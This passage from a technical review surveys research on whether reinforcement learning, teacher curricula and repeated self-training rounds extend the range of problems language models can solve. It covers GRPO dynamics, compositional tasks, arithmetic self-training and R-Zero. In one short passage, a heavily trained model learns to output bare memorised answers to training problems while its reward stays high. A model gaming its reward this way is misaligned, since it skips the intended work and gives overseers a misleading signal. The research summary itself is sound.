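NVIDIA's ProRL project (2025) is the best-known case for longer training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes to ProRL the view that earlier studies stopped after a few hundred steps, before new abilities had time to develop, and that longer training does reach new kinds of solution. Like Ring-Zero, ProRL periodically replaced the reference model. It also reset the optimizer, clearing the running averages from earlier updates.

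Yao and colleagues proposed a mechanism that would explain both the losses in short runs and the gains claimed for long ones. They considered a model choosing among a few options, where option v has probability π(v) and a raw score z_v from which softmax computes that probability. If Â(v) is how far the option's reward lies above the model's average reward and η is the learning rate, the expected change in the score simplifies to

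$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v] = \eta\,\pi(v)\,\hat{A}(v)$$

An option that the model rarely picks hardly moves, however good it is.

Suppose a familiar option earns 0.5, a rare one earns 1 and a bad one earns 0, and the model picks them 60%, 1% and 39% of the time. The average reward is 0.31. The familiar option is 0.19 above average and the rare one is 0.69 above, but how fast an option's score changes depends on this difference multiplied by the option's probability, so the familiar option's score rises more than 16 times as fast. Suppose training then moves the probabilities to 98.5%, 1% and 0.5%. The average reward is now 0.5025, so the familiar option is slightly below average and its score begins to fall, while the rare option's score rises. Yao and colleagues saw this sequence in a simulation with three options. They call the early stage, when coverage can shrink, exploitation, and the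 late stage, when it can grow, exploration.

The late stage only happens if the rare option earns more reward than the familiar one. In RLVR, every correct answer earns the same reward, so a rare correct answer has no advantage over a common one. The account works better for individual steps within a solution, because a familiar step might lead to the right answer half the time and a rare one nearly always. Even then, favoring the rare step would mostly make the model more reliable on problems it can already solve. Coverage would grow only if a step reinforced on those problems also helped it solve problems it has never solved, and the formula doesn't account for this transfer.

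Their experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B compared GRPO with a variant, GRPO-N, that learns only from below-average attempts. Making those attempts less likely shifts probability to the model's other possible outputs, in proportion to how likely each already was. On the 2025 AIME, the two methods had nearly the same pass@1, but GRPO left pass@256 at the base model's 46.7% while GRPO-N raised it to 66.7%, or six more problems out of 30. On the 2024 AIME, both methods raised pass@256 from the base model's 66.7% to 73.3%. These results suggest that preserving variety can protect coverage and sometimes extend it. But the experiments compare finished models, so they don't show coverage falling and then recovering within one run.

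Ring-Zero found the opposite order, with coverage growing early and then levelling off. Different starting models may explain the discrepancy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B specializes in mathematics and already reasons in steps, so before reinforcement learning it may already have learned what Ring-Zero's general-purpose base model learned in its discovery phase. This would reconcile the early results, but it wouldn't establish that coverage grows late in training, which neither experiment measured.

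### What training changed inside a small model

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of a 1.5-billion-parameter model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates that activity into features, many of which people can interpret. They trained a single autoencoder on activity from the base model and all the later checkpoints so that they could follow each feature through training.

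The features that grew the most were those that respond to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the starts of new reasoning steps. Adding these features to the base model's activity, without any training, raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%. Reinforcement learning had raised it to 17.5%. On correctness alone, the base model scored 27.5% and the reinforcement-trained model 30.8%, so this short run mostly taught the model to use the required format.

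They then tested whether the trained model could solve problems that the base model could not. Using a mathematics-specialized model of the same size, they found 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but the trained model got right. When they sampled 64 attempts at each problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once.

This is a clear case of sharpening, but it is weak evidence about a ceiling. GSM8K is an easy benchmark, and the base model already solved these problems on 23.5% of attempts on average and solved 78% of them when given eight attempts. Problems this easy could hardly have revealed new coverage, even if training had produced some on other problems.

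Prompting seems to recover less of the gain from reinforcement learning when problems are harder. On GSM8K, putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised the base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% that reinforcement learning achieved without examples. On the harder MATH-500 set, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 36.0% to 61.4%, while the examples raised it only to 45.2%, about a third of that gain.

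Du and colleagues also found that a plateau in their training was an artifact of a learning rate that shrank on a schedule. When they restarted from the plateau with a constant rate for another 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format reached 40.8%, against 30.0% for the base model. They consider this a modest but real gain in reasoning. The percentages fit a test of 120 questions, which would make the gain 13 questions. Ring-Zero used a constant learning rate throughout, so a shrinking rate can't explain its plateau.

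More training on the same problems can also go wrong. In one heavily trained run, the model learned to output bare answers to the training problems, so its average response to them shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high. It still wrote normal solutions to new problems. Rewards can stay high for a long time in such a run without the model getting any practice at reasoning.

### When every attempt fails

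Long runs also have trouble with the problems that matter most for coverage. GRPO scores each attempt only against other attempts at the same problem. When one attempt in a group of eight is correct, it scores about 2.65 and each wrong one scores about −0.38, so the update makes the correct attempt more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so each attempt scores 0, however close it came to a correct answer, and the problem has no effect on the reward part of the update. The same happens when all eight succeed, though then there is little left to learn from the problem.

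A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will get at least one success in eight attempts with probability

$$1 - 0.99^8 \approx 0.077$$

or about 8%. The other 92% of groups are wasted. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the general formula for a group of G attempts with success probability p. Assuming the attempts are independent, the group contains both a success and a failure with probability

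$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

The share of informative groups is highest when p is one half, where it is more than 99% for groups of eight. When p is very small, the share is roughly Gp, so a problem the model solves a tenth as often gives it about a tenth as many chances to learn.

The Tsinghua paper's longest GRPO run went through its training problems about 29 times. If p, the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, stays at 1%, there is about a 10% chance that all 29 groups of attempts fail and the model never learns anything from the problem directly. At p = 0.1%, that chance is 79%, and the model needs about 87 passes for an even chance of getting at least one group with a success. Longer training therefore helps with rare successes, but the number of passes needed rises steeply as p falls.

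With the 104-billion-parameter model, Tang and colleagues found that two variants of GRPO that give unlikely tokens more weight reduced the share of all-failed groups much faster than ordinary GRPO, but were less stable. Even with these variants, the model learns nothing from a group while all of its attempts fail. To get its first success on a problem it always fails, it has to improve on other problems and transfer what it learns.

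### Borrowing solutions from a teacher

Cai and colleagues gave the model worked solutions to a few problems at the edge of its ability, rather than waiting for transfer, and then returned to reinforcement learning. They did this for three rounds with each of five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Each round begins with the student model making up to 256 attempts at every training problem, repeated with three random seeds. This gives a rough estimate of how many attempts it needs for its first success. The researchers then pick 20 to 43 problems near the boundary of what the student can solve, including some it solves only after more than 32 attempts and others it doesn't solve in 256. A teacher model, which the paper doesn't name, writes a solution to each, including a check halfway through and a look at an alternative approach. The student trains on these solutions, then trains with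 GRPO on problems chosen to be hard but to include enough that it can sometimes solve.

Across the five models and three test sets (the 2024 and 2025 AIME and MATH500), the curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the base models had left 538 test problems unsolved in 256 attempts, and the curriculum models solved 226 of these. The curriculum models left 350 problems unsolved, including 38 that the base models had solved.

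Some of the starting scores look too low. One of the five models, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, solved only 15.2% of MATH500 on the first attempt, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 49.8%. Something in the test setup, perhaps a limit on answer length, may have lowered its score. If so, training could raise pass@256 just by teaching the model to finish its answers. Qwen3-8B's starting score also looks suspicious, because ordinary RLVR tripled its pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, which is higher than the 33.3% it reached with the curriculum. Without these two models, the average gain is still 8.7 points, so the doubtful scores don't account for the result.

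For three of the models, the paper also reports how many of the 1,948 training problems the model still couldn't solve in 256 attempts after each round. This is close to a direct test of whether a second round lets a model solve more problems than the first did.

| Model | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61 | 49 | 46 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 113 | 41 | 43 | 45 |
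| Qwen3-8B | 88 | 71 | 58 | 48 |

For the two Qwen2.5 models, nearly all the growth in coverage came in round 1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became more reliable in later rounds, and the number of problems it typically solved on the first try rose from 1,070 to 1,248, but its coverage didn't grow. This is the same pattern as in Ring-Zero, even though each round brought new solutions from the teacher.

Qwen3-8B had fewer unsolved problems after every round, which is the pattern IDA needs, but it may simply have learned the problems it was shown. The teacher had written solutions to 60 problems that the model couldn't solve (10 in round 1, 20 in round 2 and 30 in round 3), and the number of unsolved problems fell by only 40. The drop for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is harder to explain that way, because its unsolved problems fell by 72 in round 1, when the teacher had solved just 15 of them. Memorizing training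 problems also can't explain the gains on the test sets.

Sorting problems by difficulty brings in no more information from outside the model than RLVR already does, since it uses only the model's own attempts and the answer key. The teacher's solutions do add outside information, because they can contain steps that the student failed to find in hundreds of attempts. Other curriculum methods make a hard problem easier by starting the model partway through a solution. If the model has never solved the problem, that solution must also come from outside the model.

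Each model received little outside help, at most about a hundred solutions over three rounds. That is too little to teach much mathematics, so the solutions may mainly have taught habits such as checking work and trying a second approach. However, Kim and colleagues found that learning a teacher's reasoning style without new knowledge made a model more accurate but did little for its coverage. Cai and colleagues compared only the base model, ordinary RLVR and their full method, so their results can't separate the effect of the teacher from that of choosing better problems.

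A simple experiment would be to train the model on its own correct solutions, instead of the teacher's, for the problems it solves after 33 to 256 attempts. If coverage still grew, the loop could expand it without a teacher. If it didn't, each round would depend on solutions from a model that can already solve the next problems.

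## Experiments on whether training combines old skills into new ones

Public benchmarks can't show whether a loop can extend a model's coverage without a teacher, because outsiders rarely know what was in the base model's pretraining data. When a trained model solves a new kind of problem, it may have learned a new method or recalled one from pretraining. Several groups have therefore invented tasks that let them control what the model knows beforehand. Most of their experiments test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

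### Chaining invented functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 short functions that each change a string of characters. One deletes adjacent duplicate characters, turning "tiheass" into "tiheas", and another puts brackets around every character. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so a model couldn't guess from the names what they did.

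An 8-billion-parameter Llama model first learned the functions one at a time. It was given a function's code and a string, and worked out the output. It then trained on about 116,000 of its own correct answers, with the code deleted from the questions. Later questions never included the code, so the model had to rely on memory.

Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model only for producing the correct final string. One copy of the model trained on single functions, another on pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), and a third on a mixture of the two. Training used some of the functions, and the tests used combinations of the others.

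Practice on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains. Practice that included pairs raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on chains of three functions and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, although the model had never trained on a chain longer than two. Each additional function cut accuracy by about half or more, and accuracy on chains of six was at most about 2%.

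Training also increased coverage. On single functions and pairs, the starting model closed much of the gap with more attempts, similar to the result in the Tsinghua study. But on longer chains, the trained model's lead widened. For chains of five, it grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. If amplification means best-of-1,024, Amp(M1) clearly beats Amp(M0) here.

Yuan and colleagues didn't run a second round on longer chains, but their figures suggest that the model would have had some successes to learn from. At a success rate of 4%, about 48% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success.

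They also had another model classify the failures on chains of three functions. Before practice on pairs, more than half of the failures came from ignoring the combination altogether, for example by working through only one function. After practice, that mistake disappeared, and most of the remaining failures were errors on a single function within a correct plan. The model had learned to work through the functions in order, so making each step more reliable would now let it finish longer chains, as in the 20-step example.

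This habit carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine a few numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model had already learned the two-number version but had received no reinforcement learning on Countdown. Practice on pairs of string functions raised its accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, while practice on single string functions raised it only to about 20%. On four-number puzzles, the model that practiced on pairs reached about 6%, and the others stayed near zero. A model with the same string practice but no training on two-number puzzles failed completely.

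Supervised training on correct attempts did much worse than reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues ran six rounds of it on the same kind of pairs, collecting new attempts from the latest model each round. This is roughly the simplest possible IDA loop. It reached 15% on pairs and never more than 2.6% on chains of three, while reinforcement learning on pairs reached 64% and 27%.

### Problems the starting model never solved

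The habit of chaining probably wasn't new to the model. Llama's pretraining data included a great deal of code and mathematics, much of it with nested functions. The 116,000 single-function examples may then have trained it to apply one function and stop. If so, practice on pairs restored an old ability. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) make a related objection in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, that in a large pretrained model it is hard to separate new combinations from patterns that pretraining already supported.

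They avoided the problem by training a small model from scratch on an invented language of 20 symbols. Its rules allow replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", for example, and in each problem the model must shrink a long string to a single symbol. The pretraining data applied one rule at a time. Reinforcement learning then rewarded any properly formatted answer that ended in the right symbol, without checking whether the steps obeyed the rules. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, and the harder problems were those whose ordinary step-by-step solution didn't fit.

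On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 test problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning on easier levels only, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step instead of going through "bc". This resembles the item-shuffling task, where M1 learns to do in one call what took M0 two. The widened model in the example of 100 problems also needed this transfer from easier problems to harder ones, and here a reward for the final answer was enough to produce it.

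The pretrained model's score of zero depends on the length limit, though. If it had been allowed longer answers, it might have solved some of these problems by ordinary steps. Training gave it shorter ways to solve them, which extend what it can do only because its answers are limited in length.

In this experiment too, supervised training on correct attempts stalled, and the records of each step suggest that it stalled because the model learned invalid shortcuts. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the successes and 9 of the 12 failures. Copying the successes teaches the shortcut, because half of them contain it. GRPO scores each success at about 1.73 and each failure at about −0.58, so the scores of the 11 attempts containing the shortcut add up to about −1.73, and the model uses it less. Abdulsalam and colleagues found many more invalid shortcuts in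 the model that copied its successes. Learning shortcuts may also have held back supervised training on the string functions.

In a repeat of the test, the pretrained model Qwen3-4B was trained to simplify logic circuits. Of 160 problems whose ordinary solution was too long, the trained model solved 57 within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts. Training had never required one particular simplification, but the trained model used it on 7 of the 9 circuits where it applied.

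Rewarding only complete solutions can fail when none of the problems are easy. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) based its programming puzzles, which use a custom notation, on a 2010 computer game about sorting robots. On one family of puzzles, a version of Qwen3-4B solved nothing in 128 attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress, because every attempt failed.

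They then rewarded each program for the share of its tests that it passed. A program that passed six tests out of ten scored higher than one that passed three, so the model could learn even when every attempt failed overall. Partial credit alone soon stopped helping, and complete solutions were still very rare. After this warm-up, they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. The model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then it abruptly learned to solve nearly every puzzle and ended at 100% on the test puzzles.

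All of those puzzles belong to one family and can be solved with the same basic strategy, so the jump may reflect a single discovery. It still contradicts the claim that reinforcement learning can't teach a model to reliably solve problems that it previously failed in all of many attempts. However, the developer had to supply a more informative verifier, which is easier for programs, because they can be checked with separate tests, than for mathematics problems with one final answer.

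### What pretraining has to supply

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all of the training data in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They generated arithmetic word problems from graphs in which each quantity depends on earlier ones. The number of operations in the graph sets the difficulty. A template turns the graph into a story, such as one about animals in zoos or teachers in schools, so the same calculation can appear in different settings. They counted a solution as correct only if the answer and every step were right, which rules out lucky guesses.

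One experiment used models with 100 million parameters, pretrained on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. The models then had reinforcement learning on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. Whichever range was used, this raised pass@1 on new problems with 2 to 10 operations but not pass@128. The base model only sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts, and its score on problems with 15 to 20 operations was close to zero. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on both ranges, with a gain of up to 42 points. Training mostly on easier problems, or on problems with 17 to 20 operations, didn't give the same benefit.

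Zhang and colleagues concluded that coverage grows when training uses problems at the "edge of competence", which the model usually fails but sometimes solves. They advise choosing problems that the model fails on the first attempt but solves within k attempts, and repeating the selection as the model improves. This procedure would be an IDA loop with best-of-k as the amplifier, but they didn't test it.

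Zhang and colleagues think this explains the Tsinghua result, because pretraining already covers standard mathematics and code problems well. That can't be the whole explanation, because coverage fell in the Tsinghua group's training run even though the base model had left about a third of the training problems unsolved. One difference is that Zhang and colleagues' hardest problems were longer versions of problems the model could already do, whereas a hard competition problem may need an idea the model lacks.

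A further experiment measured how much prior exposure a skill needs. The base model saw problems of every length in one setting, but any problems it saw in a second setting had only two operations. When these two-operation problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model's skills didn't transfer to the second setting, even after reinforcement learning that included it. At 1%, they transferred even to problems with 20 operations. That small share still gave the model a lot of practice, since 1% of 10 billion tokens is 100 million.

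Zhang and colleagues also tried mid-training, an extra stage of ordinary next-token training between pretraining and reinforcement learning. With the same amount of compute, mid-training on problems with 11 to 14 operations followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Mid-training supplies worked solutions, so a loop that learns only from the model's own attempts would not be able to use it.

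Reinforcement learning may not teach a model to combine basic skills if it has never seen them combined. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems, each of which depended on the answer to the one before. Accuracy rose substantially if the earlier supervised training had included chains of two, but otherwise didn't improve at all, even though the model could do the separate parts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

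The choice of training problems probably explains much of the difference. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their starting model sometimes solved. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained directly on longer chains, which a model that had never seen a pair may have solved too rarely to learn from. Abdulsalam and colleagues also found that the base model's experience of chaining matters. They compared pretraining datasets with the same number of shrinking steps, and reinforcement learning produced far fewer shortcuts when the data had fewer of those steps in a row. Real base models have been trained on many multi-step arguments in common subjects, so they probably get enough experience of chaining more easily than a model trained on an invented task.

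### How chaining multiplies skills

A model with n basic skills that can apply any d of them in a row has n choices at each of d steps, which gives

$$n^d$$

possible chains. With 25 functions, there are 625 pairs, 15,625 chains of three and about 244 million chains of six. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) uses the same kind of count to argue that training a model separately on every combined task is infeasible.

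Some of these chains are equivalent. Three of the 25 string functions duplicate others in the list (two functions rotate a string in the same way, for instance), and reversing a string before sorting it gives the same result as sorting it alone. But the 22 distinct functions still give 113 million possible chains of six.

An IDA loop can therefore expand the set of problems it solves even if its stock of basic skills stays fixed. If it had to learn each chain separately, it would need a success on every one, but a model that has learned how to chain can attempt them all. Each new basic skill then adds many more chains to attempt. Going from 25 functions to 26, for example, adds 1,951 chains of three.

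Falling accuracy doesn't cancel this growth, although few of the chains would be worth solving. If the reported accuracies held for all 25 functions, one attempt at each pair would solve about 400 of the 625, and one attempt at each chain of four would solve about 59,000 of the 390,625. Each extra function multiplies the number of chains by 25 but cuts accuracy by a factor of only two or three.

Some combinations are also harder to learn than others of the same size. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that, on the Countdown task, models learned expressions that divided the work evenly before deep, lopsided ones. Models stayed unreliable on one lopsided shape even when the depth was the same.

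Chaining can't supply a missing basic skill. Functions that only reorder or delete letters will never put a new letter into a string, however many a model applies. This is an obstruction in Christiano's sense, and more rounds of the same loop won't remove it. The model that wasn't trained on two-number puzzles hit such a limit in Countdown.

A missing method can be just as limiting. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave models problems that ask for an unknown starting number, which are easiest to solve by working backwards from the result. A model taught only to work forwards solved about 11% of the longer problems both before and after reinforcement learning. A model taught both methods, but not when to use each, improved from 27% to 94%. Reinforcement learning quickly taught the second model to choose the right method, but didn't lead the first to invent working backwards.

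### From invented tasks to mathematics and code

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that real reasoning doesn't divide into skills as neatly as their functions do, but other studies mostly support their finding that training on separate skills isn't enough to teach a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often brought accuracy on each above 69%, but models that had mastered two skills usually failed on problems that needed both. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested operations on data structures, such as inserting an item into a list or search tree. Training on single operations did little to improve performance on sequences of them, while training on sequences improved both. They also found preliminary signs of the same pattern in realistic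 tasks where a model calls outside tools.

Programming is a partial exception. Sun and colleagues trained models to write simulations of a bouncing ball. In some training problems the container rotated, and in others an object did. The models then did fairly well on problems where both rotated. They did worst on problems that needed a different kind of insight, such as recognizing a starting position that makes the motion repeat exactly.

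The most direct test in mathematics is *Composition-RL* (2026), which links existing problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. Compared with training on ordinary problems, training on linked pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. These gains may come more from solving each part reliably than from a new ability to combine skills. If the three parts are independent, a model that solves each part 74% of the time solves the whole chain 40% of the time, and raising the rate per part to 89% would raise that to about 70%. The figures are also average accuracies, so we can't tell from them whether coverage grew.

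The string task leaves out a large part of real mathematics. A question such as func_2(func_16(x)) specifies which functions to use and in what order, whereas a mathematician usually has to find the chain. The number of possible chains, n to the power d, is what makes chaining so valuable, but it also makes the right chain hard to find. Countdown is closer to this situation because the model has to find the expression itself. The best model in Yuan and colleagues' experiment solved only about 6% of Countdown puzzles with four numbers.

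## Repeated rounds of self-training: longer sums and self-made problems

Most studies in this debate measure one round of training, but IDA needs gains that continue over many rounds. Arithmetic is a convenient test of this because longer sums are harder problems of the same kind, and researchers can compute the right answers to test the model afterwards. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) ran dozens of rounds in which a model trained on its own answers to problems slightly harder than those it had seen before.

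### Sums that grow by one digit a round

The main model had 14 million parameters and no pretraining. It first learned from 2 million correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits, written backwards with the units first. This is the order people use when adding by hand, and it means each digit of the answer depends on only two other digits and a carry.

In the first round, the researchers generated 50,000 sums of 17-digit numbers and the model answered them. Nobody checked the answers. The model then trained for another 1,500 steps on a mixture of these answers and the original correct sums. In the next round it answered 18-digit sums, trained on those answers too, and so on. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although nobody had given it the answer to any sum of numbers longer than 16 digits.

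This version of the loop has no amplifier in the usual sense, since the model attempts each sum once and keeps its answer. The gains come from transfer. A model trained on sums of up to n digits usually gets sums of n+1 digits right too, and training on those answers prepares it for sums of n+2 digits.

The transfer also grew stronger with more rounds. Lee and colleagues measured how many digits beyond its training the model could handle with over 99% accuracy, and found that this rose roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so later rounds could take bigger steps. When each round included every length the model had already mastered, the model reached the same lengths in far fewer rounds. In multiplication, going from 5-digit to 10-digit numbers took 19 rounds on a faster schedule instead of 41. For sums, the faster schedule relied on test scores, so it used some correct answers from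 outside the loop. Pretrained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters progressed faster than the small model, and the 3-billion-parameter model was the fastest.

Adding in the ordinary direction is harder, because the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry that starts at the last digit. A model that started with 10-digit sums got worse after a few rounds of training on its own answers. Most of its wrong answers on long sums were missing digits, so the researchers discarded any answer more than two digits shorter than the longest in its batch. With this filter, the model stayed above 98% accuracy on sums of up to 70 digits after 60 rounds, and did well up to about 75. The filter needs no answer key, but it relies on a person knowing that the sum of two long numbers can't be short.

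Multiplication needed a stronger filter. Lee and colleagues trained five models from different random starts and kept an answer only if at least four models agreed on it. On problems with one 5-digit and one 6-digit number, a single model was right 31% of the time on average, while 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were right. Wrong answers to a long multiplication seldom coincide, so agreement is good evidence of correctness. The vote is an amplifier because the five models together give better answers than one model does. With no filter, accuracy on 6-digit by 6-digit problems was 13.7% after seven rounds. With both filters, the models were almost perfect up to 9-digit by 9-digit problems by round 31.

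These results are the clearest case of self-training that keeps working over repeated rounds, but the tasks suit it unusually well. Long addition repeats one small step, so the model never has to invent a method. The researchers also knew exactly how to make the next problem slightly harder, which nobody can do reliably for mathematics in general. Self-training also requires a model that can already solve some problems slightly harder than those it was trained on. When the model had to multiply without writing out intermediate steps, it did poorly on such problems, and self-training couldn't start.

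### How errors build up

Suppose that each new model inherits all of its predecessor's mistakes and adds new ones on 2% of the answers that were still right. After ten rounds, the share of right answers is

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.817$$

so about 18% are wrong. Over the 84 rounds from 16 to 100 digits, one digit at a time, the same rate would leave about 82% wrong. To finish those 84 rounds with only 2% wrong, the model could add a new mistake to no more than about one answer in 4,200 per round. Backwards addition works without a filter because the model is very nearly always right about the next length.

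A constant rate is too optimistic if wrong answers make the next model worse. Lee and colleagues found that a model was usually less accurate on n+1 digits than the n-digit answers it was trained on. The next round's answers are therefore worse again, and the decline speeds up until the model fails completely, which they call an "error avalanche".

In other respects the calculation is too pessimistic, because a model can learn the general rule and treat a few wrong examples as exceptions. When the researchers added errors to the training answers, the model tolerated them up to a certain share, and then its accuracy crashed. It tolerated more errors at round 20 than at round 5. Random wrong numbers did less harm than errors resembling the model's own, such as a missing digit near the end, probably because a model can learn a consistent mistake as if it were a rule. But the model's accuracy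 on the 19-digit sums it had originally got wrong fell further as training went on.

To help, a filter has to carry some information about which answers are right. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter language models on their own text for ten generations. Without a filter, the text's compositionality (roughly, how regularly complex expressions are built from simpler parts) rose at first and then fell. Filtering by success at a task sustained the gain, but discarding text at random did not.

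### One copy sets problems for another

Most subjects have no equivalent of adding a digit to get the next problem. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write its own mathematics problems. They made two copies of a base model, a Challenger that sets problems and a Solver that answers them, and trained each in turn.

The Challenger's reward depends on how much the Solver's answers vary. The Solver answers each problem ten times, and if p̂ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the reward is

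$$1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

less a penalty for problems worded like others in the same batch. If all ten answers agree, the reward is 0, and if five agree, it is 1. The Challenger therefore learns to write problems that the Solver finds difficult but not hopeless. It then writes 8,000 problems, and the researchers keep those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The most common answer becomes the answer key, and the Solver trains on these problems with GRPO. No person or outside program supplies a problem or an answer.

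The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion parameters. The scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks. The researchers measured how many labels were correct by comparing them with answers from Google's Gemini.

| Round | Solver's score | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% |
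| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% |

About five-sixths of the total gain came in round 1. The next two rounds added about one point combined, and the fourth lost more than that. The labels got steadily worse as the problems got harder. A separate check against GPT-4o found higher label accuracy in the first three rounds (79%, 69% and 63%) but the same downward trend.

Huang and colleagues doubt that bad labels are the main cause of the reversal. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline after round 1, when 70.6% of its labels were right. The 4-billion-parameter model was still improving in round 3, when fewer than half of its labels were right. The larger models took longer to decline, but all of them eventually got worse. When one model both set and solved the problems, its score peaked in round 1, and its labels were less accurate in every round. The researchers suspect that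 a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same method for longer, 15 rounds in all, and tested the 4-billion-parameter model on 500 problems it hadn't trained on. Pass@1 peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and had fallen to 28.9% by round 15. Pass@8 rose from 73.8% in round 2 to 75.4% in round 4, a gain of about 8 problems, then fell to 55.6% by round 15, a loss of about 99. The average number of different correct solutions among the eight attempts also fell, from 2.6 to 1.4, which is an example of diversity loss. Performance rose and fell similarly with five other self-training methods.

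Some of this drop may come from how the model wrote its answers. Wang and colleagues marked an answer correct only if it matched the key exactly, and elsewhere in the paper the untrained model scores 68% on problems from the same collection. If later rounds changed the format of the model's answers, its score would fall even where its mathematics was sound. But a change in format wouldn't easily explain why correct solutions also became more alike.

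### Telling good answers from bad

Training by majority vote can make a model worse at a problem it often solves. Suppose it gives the right answer 35% of the time and the same wrong answer 45% of the time. Training with an answer key would make the right answer more common, but a majority vote will usually reward the wrong one, and with enough training the right answer will almost disappear. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds a similar pattern of early success and later collapse across methods that reward a model using only its own outputs. It also shows that such training converges on a sharpened version of the model's initial behavior.

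How much a model can gain from judging its own work is measurable. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the *generation-verification gap* as the improvement in accuracy when a judge sorts a model's answers. If f is the model that writes the answers and g is the judge, the gap is

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here J is average accuracy, û_g is the judge's score for an answer, and w turns that score into a weight, such as 1 for answers to keep and 0 for answers to discard. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. If a model gets 60 of 100 answers right and keeps 50 answers, 40 of them right, accuracy rises from 60% to 80% and the gap is 20 percentage points. In IDA terms, the gap is how much more accurate Amp(M0) is than M0 when the model's own judgement is the amplifier. The next model improves by at least the gap minus any accuracy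 lost in distillation, so when the gap reaches zero, this kind of amplification no longer helps.

Song and colleagues ran several rounds of self-training with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed whatever the model's size. Pass@k rose at small k and fell at large k. The gap probably closed because a model soon learns to write only answers that it would accept. It then can't filter out the remaining wrong answers, because it judges them to be right.

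The gap also depends heavily on the task. On trivia questions it stayed below one point for every model size tested, because recognizing the right answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. On small sudoku puzzles, where a person can easily check a finished grid, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved only 8.8%, but judging its own answers raised that by 17 points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained practically nothing, so a task that is easy for a person to check can still be too hard for a model to check. With some methods of judging, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with pretraining compute. A base model's ability to judge answers can therefore limit self-training, as can its ability to produce them.

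The figure of two or three rounds is now mainly of historical interest. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, were not trained to reason at length, and gave a single short verdict on each answer. A current reasoning model can write thousands of words while checking an answer.

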